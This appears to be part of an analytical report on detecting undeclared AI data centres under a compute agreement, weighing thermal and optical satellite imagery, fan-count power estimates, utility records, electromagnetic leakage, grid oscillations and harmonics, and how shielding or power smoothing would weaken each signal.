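A data centre's fan-cooled outdoor coils warm and cool with the weather, because they must be warmer than the air to lose heat to it. If a coil stays 10 K above the air, and the air varies from 15 °C at night to 30 °C by day, the coil varies from 25 to 40 °C. The roof's temperature varies even more because the sun heats it. Scher and Thiergart hoped that a narrow temperature range over the day might separate data centres from other buildings, but the simplest form of that idea is inconsistent with these temperature swings.

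The temperature difference between the equipment and the air could still be fairly steady, and analysts could look for that instead. This would rule out many offices, shops and warehouses, whose equipment runs less at night, but not plants that also work around the clock. SatVu's own examples include refineries and a gas plant photographed at night, and *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company wants to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns in the same way.

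Heavy industry of this kind is fairly easy to exclude, because some of its parts are far too hot to belong to a data centre. Friedland describes an existing system, VIIRS Nightfire, that could help by calculating the temperature of infrared sources at night. The group that runs it monitors more than 20,000 sites, including gas flares.

The buildings hardest to distinguish from a hidden data centre are those with equipment that stays only moderately warm all night. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, is large, has few windows, and releases heat day and night through rows of outdoor fans. Hospitals, food factories, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centres can also need constant cooling. If a country has a million sizeable buildings and one in a hundred belongs to this group, even a perfect test for steady heat would leave 10,000 candidates.

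The same test could reject sites it should find. Demand for AI services rises and falls during the day, and training runs stop when hardware fails. Bitcoin mines in Texas often shut down when electricity is expensive, so even the Rockdale mine would look unsteady on some days.

Current satellites are also poorly suited to this measurement. HotSat-2 passes near noon and midnight, and sunlight interferes with the noon image. ECOSTRESS covers more hours, but its pixels mix the cooling equipment with the roof and the ground around it. Analysts could compare midnight images from many nights, including weekends, to at least distinguish sites that run continuously from those that follow a working week. A larger constellation would make this practical for a list of suspect sites. Doing the same for a whole country would multiply the 600,000 scenes by the number of nights.

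### A blind trial

A field trial could replace most of these arguments with measurements. Its organisers would choose several regions where data-centre operators agreed to share hourly records of their power use. The data centres should range from about 1 to 100 MW and include fan-cooled, evaporatively cooled and idle ones. The regions should also contain plenty of refrigerated warehouses, factories and bitcoin mines. Imaging a region of 10,000 square kilometres once would take 625 SatVu scenes, few enough that the organisers could repeat the imaging in different seasons, by day and by night.

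The analysts would receive the images without addresses or power records, and would have no internet access, so that they couldn't look up known data centres. They would have to submit a ranked list of suspected sites, with an estimate of each site's power, before the organisers revealed the answers. The list should also state separately whether each site was running and whether it held AI chips, so that success at one task wouldn't be mistaken for success at another.

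The trial would need many more innocent buildings than data centres. If analysts examine $n$ innocent buildings and flag none, the false positive rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 innocent buildings with no false alarms. Thirty data centres in a size class would be enough for a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 27 of them would indicate a rate between about 73% and 98%.

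A second team should search the same regions using only ordinary satellite photographs, because large data centres are often recognisable without thermal data. The comparison would be most useful for sites with 5,000 chips drawing about 6 MW, the size in Scher and Thiergart's scenario. If the team with thermal images found many more of these sites, with few enough false alarms for inspectors to visit every suspected site, then splitting a cluster would hide it much less effectively than Scher and Thiergart expect. If both teams found the same sites, the money for thermal satellites would be better spent on other methods.

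## How small a facility can be and still be recognised

Ordinary satellite photographs don't record heat, but the sharpest ones show cooling equipment, which searchers can recognise without knowing its temperature. How small a site can be and still be recognised therefore depends on how much cooling equipment it needs and how many unrelated buildings have the same equipment.

### Cooling equipment as a clue

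According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where transformers step down the voltage from the grid. Many other sites have generators and substations, and a substation beside a data centre may serve its neighbours. Cooling is more informative because operators must size it for the heat, which equals the electricity the site takes in.

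Cooling towers have a few large fans and are fairly easy to recognise. Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped refrigeration machines with many small fans on top. Counting those fans requires an image with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so only the cooling towers connected to them are visible.

A few very large sites have no visible cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a campus in Indiana with an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Like many Amazon data centres, it cools directly with outside air and has no external cooling infrastructure. The campus is still conspicuous because it has 18 buildings with generators around them, but a 10 MW building of the same design would have far fewer features to identify it by. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as operators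 pack more power into the same space.

### Estimating power from fans

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it helps them estimate power. From power they can estimate a site's computing capacity and cost. The calculation has two steps:

$$P_{\text{IT}}=\frac{n\,q}{k},\qquad P_{\text{total}}=P_{\text{IT}}\times\text{PUE}$$

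$P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power of the computing equipment (IT power), $n$ is the number of cooling units, and $q$ is the heat each can remove. The factor $k$ allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by the IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

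Epoch calculates $q$ from the type of equipment, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a relationship derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit.

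That match confirms how much heat the towers could remove, but not how much power the building uses. Epoch estimates only 79 MW of IT power for each of the site's first three buildings, less than half of what seven such towers could handle. Google presumably installed plenty of spare cooling capacity. At a hidden site, an analyst without other documents could easily count such spare capacity as in use and overestimate the computing there.

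Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it knew the true capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had only another estimate for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the largest errors were initially bigger, and Epoch then tuned the model partly on these same reference cases, so the agreement overstates how well the model would do at a new site.

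Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size.

### What photographs showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two large sites whose locations were already public: a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus computing site in Memphis, Tennessee.

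At Ajman, the photographs contradicted one of the owner's claims. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows large areas without foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The report notes that Khazna may have meant something else by the term. The company moved its completion date from late 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images better.

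At Memphis, three substations are visible. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one, and the report estimates about the same for another because it is similar in size. The utility later announced 142 MW and 150 MW, which roughly confirmed this. Epoch's cooling model gave 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, and the published figure is 300 MW. The range is correct, but a verifier would often need to know whether a site was nearer 200 or 500 MW. The report's author also worked on Epoch's catalogue, so the comparison isn't an independent test of the method.

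Aerial photographs also exposed a permit violation at Memphis. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but those from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, after xAI had removed the extra turbines and obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones.

These cases are good evidence that photographs can test an owner's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may look too generic. Its report mainly concerns sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so its doubts apply to sites five to ten times larger than Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. Ajman would have been hard to recognise early on, because five months before Khazna announced the project, the images showed only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units.

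### Finding sites without an address

Epoch finds most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, then uses images to search around the places these sources mention. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked there for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found some sites by accident, such as Microsoft and Amazon data centres near one that Meta was building in Ohio.

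On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch's estimate for November 2025, as quoted by 404 Media and used by Koopmanschap and Barten, was 15%, so coverage roughly tripled in a year. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check declarations, but it isn't a detection rate, because Epoch prioritises the largest sites and mostly limits itself to those that opened in 2024 or later. The owners of many of these sites also announced them or applied for permits. Nobody knows how much of the missing 54% Epoch looked for but didn't find, and how much it never looked for.

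Epoch AI's coverage is weakest below 100 MW, though it can recognise the equipment at smaller sites once it knows the address. Its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports that 17 cooling units were already visible on the roof of an unfinished building when the site had an estimated 16 MW of IT power.

Cost also limits searches of a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set of images covering China would cost more than $140 million, and images sharp enough to count fans would probably cost more. A government with its own satellites would not have to buy the images but would still need people or software to examine them.

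### The evidence for a 10 MW limit

Almost no software for automated detection is public. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" and points to the number of training images it would need. Joshua Clymer published an image classifier, *Data Center Classifier*, in 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on its results. They report that it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

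Four misses prove little, because a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could as easily be 4 MW as 10 MW. This gap matters because Scher and Thiergart's violator uses sites of 5,000 H100s that draw about 6 MW, and Clymer's results don't show whether the software would find them.

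The perfect record above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten sites, or 94% if there were fifty.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false positive rate. Software that flagged every large building would find every data centre above 10 MW, but it would be useless for a search. The two authors acknowledge that their 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis and that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. They also say that one such study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW. Without a false positive rate, however, the study shows only that the software can recognise data centres of that size, and a search also requires it to reject nearly everything else.

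### From cooling towers to a container

Koopmanschap and Barten give a second argument for the same limit, based on the equipment that sites of different sizes need. They compare this equipment with a US government survey of commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with this type of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
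| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor area |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, 58% of floor area |

Engineers rarely choose large cooling towers for sites below 5 to 10 MW because the towers aren't economical at that size. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where large towers would be out of place. A 1 MW site uses the same chillers as hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. A 0.1 MW site fits entirely in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of a shop or small office.

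The survey figures support this less well than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten call cooling towers anomalous and central chillers unremarkable, but only 3% of the smaller buildings have cooling towers and only 3% of all buildings have central chillers. The type of equipment therefore can't explain the difference between 10 MW and 1 MW. A 10 MW site also doesn't need a long row of towers. By Epoch's model, each large fan at Omaha can remove about 15 MW of heat, so one slightly smaller fan could serve the whole site, although an operator would probably install several in case one failed.

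A site stands out mainly when it needs a lot of cooling for the size of its building. An ordinary office needs roughly 100 watts of cooling per square metre, while a 10 MW site in 2,000 square metres needs 5,000. A 1 MW site in its own building could be just as densely packed and look just as odd. But 1 MW is also the normal cooling load of a 10,000-square-metre office block, and most large cities have many of those. For 10 MW to be normal, the building would have to cover about 100,000 square metres, as a very large hospital or shopping centre might. Sites get steadily harder to recognise as they get smaller, because more buildings could plausibly need the same amount of cooling, so there is no sharp boundary at 10 MW.

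For the same reason, a fixed limit is unlikely to hold in every country. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors, and that fans and chillers look different from country to country. A searcher also can't use the US survey to estimate how common cooling towers are in China, because China's factories, apartment blocks and climate are different.

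Even a correctly recognised data centre might contain no AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses machine learning to separate AI-oriented data centres from others, based on each facility's power, size, cooling, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and server rack density. The model was trained on sites with public evidence of AI hardware or work, and the training did not treat the remaining sites as non-AI. The paper describes the result as a screen, not a definite classification. This screen would help verifiers decide which declared data centres to examine first, but it would be harder to apply to hidden sites because much of the information it uses comes from inside the building, and their owners wouldn't publish it.

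### Electricity records

A building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking in utility records for a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night, unlike the load of most commercial buildings.

A 10 MW data centre stands out to its utility, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and bitcoin mines can have similarly flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. At 1 MW, customers that look similar include hotels, supermarkets, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, a site could go unnoticed among millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United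 States alone.

More detailed measurements could help separate AI training from other steady loads. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes an algorithm that follows this rhythm as it drifts over time. The study tests the algorithm on simulated power readings because real data were lacking, and discusses other loads that can look like training. The verifier would need a suitable meter at the data centre, because utility records usually contain only one value per hour or quarter-hour, which would average out the rhythm. The method is therefore better suited to watching a known site than to searching for a hidden one.

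Getting the records also depends on the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a site can block. The records are more useful to a government looking for private violators in its own territory, or under an agreement that gives inspectors access to them. They also omit power that is generated on site and never passes through the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity could make this common. But on-site generation involves visible equipment, such as the turbines and exhaust stacks at Memphis.

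Electricity records and photographs give overlapping evidence, because the electricity a building uses becomes the heat its cooling equipment has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent, so they overestimate how much using both narrows the list of suspects. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has both a flat load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both clues would wrongly point to it. The records are most useful where they don't fit the photographs. If a building looks like an unrefrigerated warehouse but draws 5 MW day and night, inspectors have a good reason to visit it.

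### More computing in every megawatt

Koopmanschap and Barten express their limits in H100-equivalents, but a facility's cooling and electricity needs depend on its power in megawatts, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 at 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Computing would rise about 4.5-fold while power rose by two-thirds.

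The change is clearest from one building to the next, because Epoch assigns 79 MW to each. The last column below shows how much computing would fit in 10 MW of IT power with the same mix of chips.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 14,000 |
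| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 38,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 51,000 |

The projections are uncertain because Google hadn't started construction on the last two buildings when Epoch checked in May 2026. Epoch also generally has to infer which chips a site contains from estimates of what its owner has bought. Even so, a tenfold increase in a little over four years is about 1.7-fold per year, close to the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per watt that Scher and Thiergart cite.

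If searchers could find every site with at least 10 MW of IT power but nothing smaller, the largest cluster they could miss would grow from about 5,000 H100-equivalents with the 2024 chips to about 51,000 with the 2028 chips. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters at 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that capacity would need only about 2 MW with the 2028 chips. The owner of a hidden site benefits from newer chips only if they can still obtain them, which tracking chips from the factory is meant to prevent.

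Better algorithms would let a violator do the same training run at a smaller site, even with old chips. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the site needed would shrink to about a ninth of its size in two years, or in less than a year and a half with new chips as well. These estimates are rough, and an agreement might slow the improvement by restricting research. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how much a research ban could achieve. Without a ban, a search that works well when the agreement begins could be inadequate a few years later, even if no new chips reached hidden sites.

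### Many small sites

Splitting a cluster makes each site harder to recognise, but it also gives searchers more sites to find. If each of $n$ sites has an independent probability $p$ of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites had a 5% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. To keep that chance below 50%, the violator would have to keep the risk at each site below 3.4%.

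In practice the detections wouldn't be independent. If the violator built all 20 sites to the same design, a search method that missed one would probably miss the others, and the chance of finding any of them would be lower than 64%. But one discovery could lead investigators to the remaining sites through shared suppliers, staff or network connections.

The rules also have to define what counts as one site. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI treats buildings less than 10 km apart as a single data centre if they have the same hardware owner or operator. An agreement that assessed every building separately would treat ten 1 MW buildings in one town as ten small sites, even if they were all used for the same training run.

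*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a much more extreme case, in which a violator spreads training over tens of thousands of small installations. MIRI doesn't expect anyone to recognise such installations from outside. Instead, it argues that locating nearly all AI chips at the start of an agreement would leave few to distribute. Technicians would also have to visit every installation, and any of them might report it. Challenge inspections would add to the risk of detection.

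The argument about technicians is convincing for tens of thousands of installations but much weaker for 20, which a small, carefully vetted staff could maintain. Sites of a few megawatts are therefore a particular problem, because they may already be too small to recognise in photographs and a violator would need few enough of them to limit the number of possible informants.

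## How far electromagnetic emissions carry

A site of a few megawatts can look ordinary from above, but its equipment still gives off radio waves and magnetic fields. If searchers could detect these from outside the fence, an ordinary-looking building would not be enough to hide the site. Changes in the site's power draw also disturb the electricity grid, which is a third possible signal.

### How each signal weakens

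Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. A radio wave in the open loses 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, because its power spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Obstacles cause a further loss in decibels that depends on the material and the frequency.

The 20 dB rule applies to the gigahertz signals from memory and processor clocks. Voltage regulators switch more slowly, often at several hundred kilohertz. At 500 kilohertz the near field extends about 95 metres, and within it the received power falls by 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. A receiver outside the fence would therefore be unlikely to pick up the regulators' switching frequency unless a cable carried it out of the building.

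For mains-frequency fields, the arrangement of the cables matters most. The field of a single long wire falls in proportion to distance. A large site, however, takes its power through three cables whose currents add up to zero at every instant, so their fields largely cancel. If the cables form a triangle, what remains is

$$B\approx\frac{\mu_0}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{3}{2}}\cdot\frac{I\,s}{r^2}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the magnetic constant, $I$ the current in each cable, $s$ the spacing between them and $r$ the distance. A 10 MW site supplied at 11,000 volts draws about 525 amperes per cable. With the cables 10 centimetres apart, the field is about 130 nanotesla at 10 metres and 1.3 at 100 metres. A transformer's field falls even faster, with the cube of the distance.

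Sensitive instruments can measure a field of 1 nanotesla, but the mains field in an ordinary home is typically 10 to 100 nanotesla and alternates at the same frequency as the field from a data centre's power cables. Even a clear reading would only show that someone nearby was using a lot of electricity, because any other 10 MW customer with the same cables would produce the same field.

Grid disturbances follow the power lines instead of spreading out through space. Their strength at a given point depends mainly on how large the disturbance is compared with the grid there. A swing of a few megawatts can be obvious on a local line but negligible on a national network.

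### Experiments on single graphics cards

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues reported what they believed was the first far-field attack of this kind on an AI model. They placed an antenna 2 metres from a computer with one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080, first in the open and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition. The card's memory clock leaked a signal at about 1.7 gigahertz, whose strength varied with the card's workload. Examining these variations by eye, the researchers could recognise many of the layers (successive stages of calculation) in two image-recognition models. They described the work as preliminary and gave no overall success rate.

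Xiao, Feng and colleagues reported a more thorough test in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026). They tested their system, ModelSpy, on five consumer cards with 260 model designs it hadn't seen before, and it assigned 97.6% of the recorded time to the correct type of layer. The paper's summary gives this figure next to a working distance of "up to 6 m", but the antenna was normally 1 metre from the computer. In a separate distance test with one card, accuracy was 86.7% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres.

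Accuracy stayed above 90% through walls of wood, concrete or glass. A Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer lowered it from 97.1% to 88.4%, but had almost no effect at 2 metres. Accuracy also fell to about 70% on average when the researchers trained the software on one generation of graphics cards and tested it on another. They left testing computers with several graphics cards for future work.

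In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the much fainter effect of individual weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They placed their antenna 25 centimetres from an RTX 4090 in the open, and then 100 centimetres away behind glass. At the longer distance, they needed two million recordings to test for three weights, and assumed they already knew the neighbouring ones. The correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight and close to the top for the other two. They consider the far-field attack to be of limited practical use.

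All three teams knew where the machine was and what kind of card it contained, and they were trying to learn details of a model. A searcher wants to know only whether a building contains AI chips. That is easier in one way, because a signal can be detected even when it is too weak to read in detail, so six metres is not an upper limit on detection. But a searcher would also have to recognise the signal among unknown sources, which the experiments didn't test.

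None of the three far-field experiments used a data-centre chip. On consumer cards, the memory chips sit on the circuit board, a few centimetres from the processor. An H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so the connections are much shorter and probably leak less. Its memory clock also runs at a different frequency. A range measured on a gaming card may therefore poorly predict the range for an AI server.

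### From 6 metres to a road 100 metres away

A simple calculation shows why the short range of these experiments doesn't rule out detection at a large site. Suppose that one card is just usable at 6 metres, and that a site has $N$ chips that each leak as much. Their waves are out of step with one another, so their powers add up (engineers call this incoherent addition). Compared with the single card, the signal at distance $d$ changes by

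$$\Delta L = 10\log_{10}N-20\log_{10}\frac{d}{6\ \text{m}}$$

The signal would be about 24 dB weaker at a road 100 metres away than at 6 metres. Ten thousand chips would add 40 dB, making the combined signal about 16 dB stronger than the usable signal from a single card at 6 metres, or 36 times as powerful. In the open, a site with $N$ chips would match the single card's signal at $6\sqrt{N}$ metres, which is 600 metres for 10,000 chips and about 420 metres for the 5,000-chip sites in Scher and Thiergart's scenario.

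These distances assume that nothing blocks the signal. In a data centre, the chips are inside metal server cases, in metal racks, behind other rows of racks, and often in a building with metal cladding. If all this weakened the signal by 30 dB, an assumed figure, the range for 10,000 chips would shrink from 600 metres to 19. Most of the signal might also come from the outermost racks or leave through doors and ventilation openings, so adding chips in the middle of the building would increase the range less than the formula implies.

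At 100 metres, the receiver would also be closer to many other sources than to the site. Without any losses, the signal from 10,000 chips at that distance is as strong as the signal from one card 1 metre away. With 30 dB of losses, it matches one card about 32 metres away. A single gaming computer in a nearby flat could therefore produce as much signal at the receiver as the data centre, and phones, Wi-Fi and other electronics would add more interference.

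The combined signal would also look different from that of a single card. Each chip has its own clock, and manufacturers deliberately vary clock frequencies slightly to spread the leakage over a wider band. If 10,000 chips were doing unrelated work, their variations would mostly average out, because the steady total grows with $N$ but the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. The relative variation would be about a hundredth of a single chip's, and the patterns that revealed layers in the experiments would disappear.

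Chips that train one model together are a partial exception. They all pause at nearly the same time, so their combined emissions could keep a slow rhythm even though the fine detail is lost. That rhythm might distinguish a training site from a street full of gaming computers, if a receiver could pick it up.

Searchers could also use better antennas and record for longer. Xiao and colleagues found in a preliminary test that a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres. Their recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average, whereas a parked receiver could record for an hour, 30,000 times as long. Against steady random noise, sensitivity to the presence of a signal improves with the square root of the recording time, so the longer recording would add about 22 dB. Real background noise isn't steady, so the gain would be smaller. The uncertainties are tens of decibels in both directions, so the calculation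 doesn't show whether a receiver on the road would detect the site.

### Power swings in the grid

The slow rhythm of training is much easier to measure in the site's electricity supply. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can drop close to idle power while exchanging results. The cycle takes from about a second to tens of seconds. In the paper's measurements of H100 racks during a large training job, most of the fluctuation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

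According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), an H100's power draw switches between 700 watts and about 100. Because the power supplies lose a tenth of what they take in, the load on the grid changes by 667 watts per chip. If all the chips in a cluster pause at once, the load swings by 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips, 6.7 MW for 10,000 and 3.3 MW for 5,000. These are upper estimates, since operators try to overlap calculation and communication, which makes the pauses shorter or shallower.

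Outside the building, the power swing first appears at the site's substation. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern at the rack, the data centre and the connection to the utility. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes this to training jobs synchronising the whole facility, with power draw at the largest sites changing by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. A utility with a fast enough meter at the connection would almost certainly detect these changes, but a state hiding the site can withhold the data.

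An outsider would have to measure from further away, perhaps at an ordinary socket on the same grid. China's average electricity demand is above 1,000 GW, so even a 66.7 MW swing is less than 0.01% of it. The swing would be easier to detect if its frequency matched one of the grid's natural oscillation frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines this possibility. It also worries grid operators, because such oscillations can grow.

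Choukse and colleagues give a real example of a forced oscillation from a different cause. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida began to swing by about 200 MW, and instruments recorded the oscillations across the eastern United States until operators took the plant out of service. This is good evidence that a large, regular swing can be visible very far away, but the swing was three times that of 100,000 H100s and 60 times that of 5,000. Finding the source is a separate problem, because an oscillation can be stronger in a distant part of the grid than near its source.

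Splitting the chips among several sites doesn't necessarily remove the signal. If 20 sites of 5,000 chips each trained one model in lockstep, each site's power draw would swing by 3.3 MW in the same rhythm, for a combined swing of 66.7 MW. A shared rhythm in different towns would be a striking clue. But distant sites would probably exchange results less often because the connections between them are slower. Each site could then have its own faster rhythm and share only occasional pauses with the others.

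Arc furnaces, rolling mills and electric trains also cause sudden changes in demand, but the regular rhythm of training helps distinguish it from them.

### Distorted power in American homes

The only large set of measurements taken outside data centres is of harmonics, another kind of grid disturbance. Mains voltage should rise and fall as a smooth wave 50 or 60 times a second. Electronic power supplies can draw current unevenly within each cycle, which adds smaller waves at multiples of the mains frequency and distorts the voltage for neighbouring customers. Both ordinary servers and AI servers can cause this.

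In 2024, Bloomberg compared the locations of data centres with readings from Whisker Labs, which has around a million sensors in American homes. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of large-scale data-centre activity, and more than half of the worst-affected homes were within 20 miles, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid*.

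These percentages would mean more alongside the share of all sensors that are within 50 miles of a data centre. That share must be large, because data centres tend to be near large cities, where most Americans live. If it were also three-quarters, the first result would show no connection. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometres, which is far too large an area to help anyone find a building.

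In the average American county, 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above 8% distortion, the threshold Bloomberg used. The share was more than four times as high, or about 7%, in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Most homes there still had no such reading, and a single hidden site would affect far fewer homes than Loudoun's many data centres.

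The pattern is less clear elsewhere. Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* also reports many affected homes around Denver, Seattle and Baltimore and in parts of New Jersey. Several of these are better known as large cities than as centres of AI computing. Data Center Dynamics mentions solar panels and electric cars as other possible causes, although Bloomberg considered the link with data centres too strong to be a coincidence.

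Grid operators and electricity suppliers disputed the analysis, saying that the distortion they had measured was within industry standards, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. Both sets of measurements could be correct. CleanTechnica points out that the sensors measure inside individual homes, in more detail than utilities usually have to collect. But a home's own appliances and wiring can also distort the voltage at its sockets, so a reading there doesn't show where the distortion came from.

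Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues?* (2025) objects that a correlation doesn't prove data centres are responsible, and that many of them measure and correct their power quality for their own benefit. Even if Bloomberg is right about the cause, searchers would therefore tend to find poorly filtered sites and miss well-filtered ones, whatever chips they contained.

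Bloomberg's analysis also does not cover detecting the rhythm of AI training. Harmonics repeat at least 100 times a second, while the power swings of training take about a second or more. A similar sensor network could look for these slower swings, but it would need readings several times a second instead of monthly summaries. The searching state would also have to get many sensors into homes in the other country.

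### Shielding and power smoothing

Metal shielding and power smoothing weaken different signals, and neither affects all three.

| Signal | Effect of metal shielding | Effect of power smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from chips | Can block nearly all of them | Hides the training rhythm only if the chips stay busy during pauses |
| Magnetic fields of mains cables and transformers | Little effect from ordinary enclosures | Makes the field steadier, but not weaker |
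| Disturbances in the grid | None on power swings | Removes much of the training rhythm, but not necessarily the harmonics |

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reports that some existing enclosures reduce signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB, or a factor of ten billion. That reduction would far exceed the 16 dB advantage in the 100-metre illustration. Horvath and colleagues also expect metal shielding to stop the far-field leakage they measured. Mains-frequency fields would remain, because the lowest frequencies can pass through even a closed metal cage, but these fields reveal much less about what the building contains.

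A site may be shielded for legitimate reasons. Manufacturers have to limit radio interference, and data-centre owners may want to protect their customers' models from eavesdroppers. MIRI proposes enclosures that would stop the owner of a monitored data centre from secretly sending data past the inspectors' equipment. If an agreement adopted this proposal, declared sites would also emit almost nothing at radio frequencies, so inspectors could not treat a lack of emissions as a sign of cheating.

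One way operators can smooth power is to give the chips extra calculations during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built software for this that can raise a chip's power to its maximum while slowing the training job by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster.

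The extra calculations use energy and produce heat. An H100 that spends 80% of its time at 700 watts and the rest at 100 averages 580 watts. Keeping it at 700 throughout would raise its electricity use and heat by about a fifth, which would make the site slightly easier to find by other methods. Operators can avoid part of this increase by running only enough extra calculations during the pauses to keep the chip above a minimum power lower than 700 watts.

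The other way to smooth the load on the grid is to store energy near the chips and release it when they need more. *EasyRider* (2026) presents a rack power supply that does this. An H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds, but the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. The chips still pause together, so any rhythm in their radio leakage would remain.

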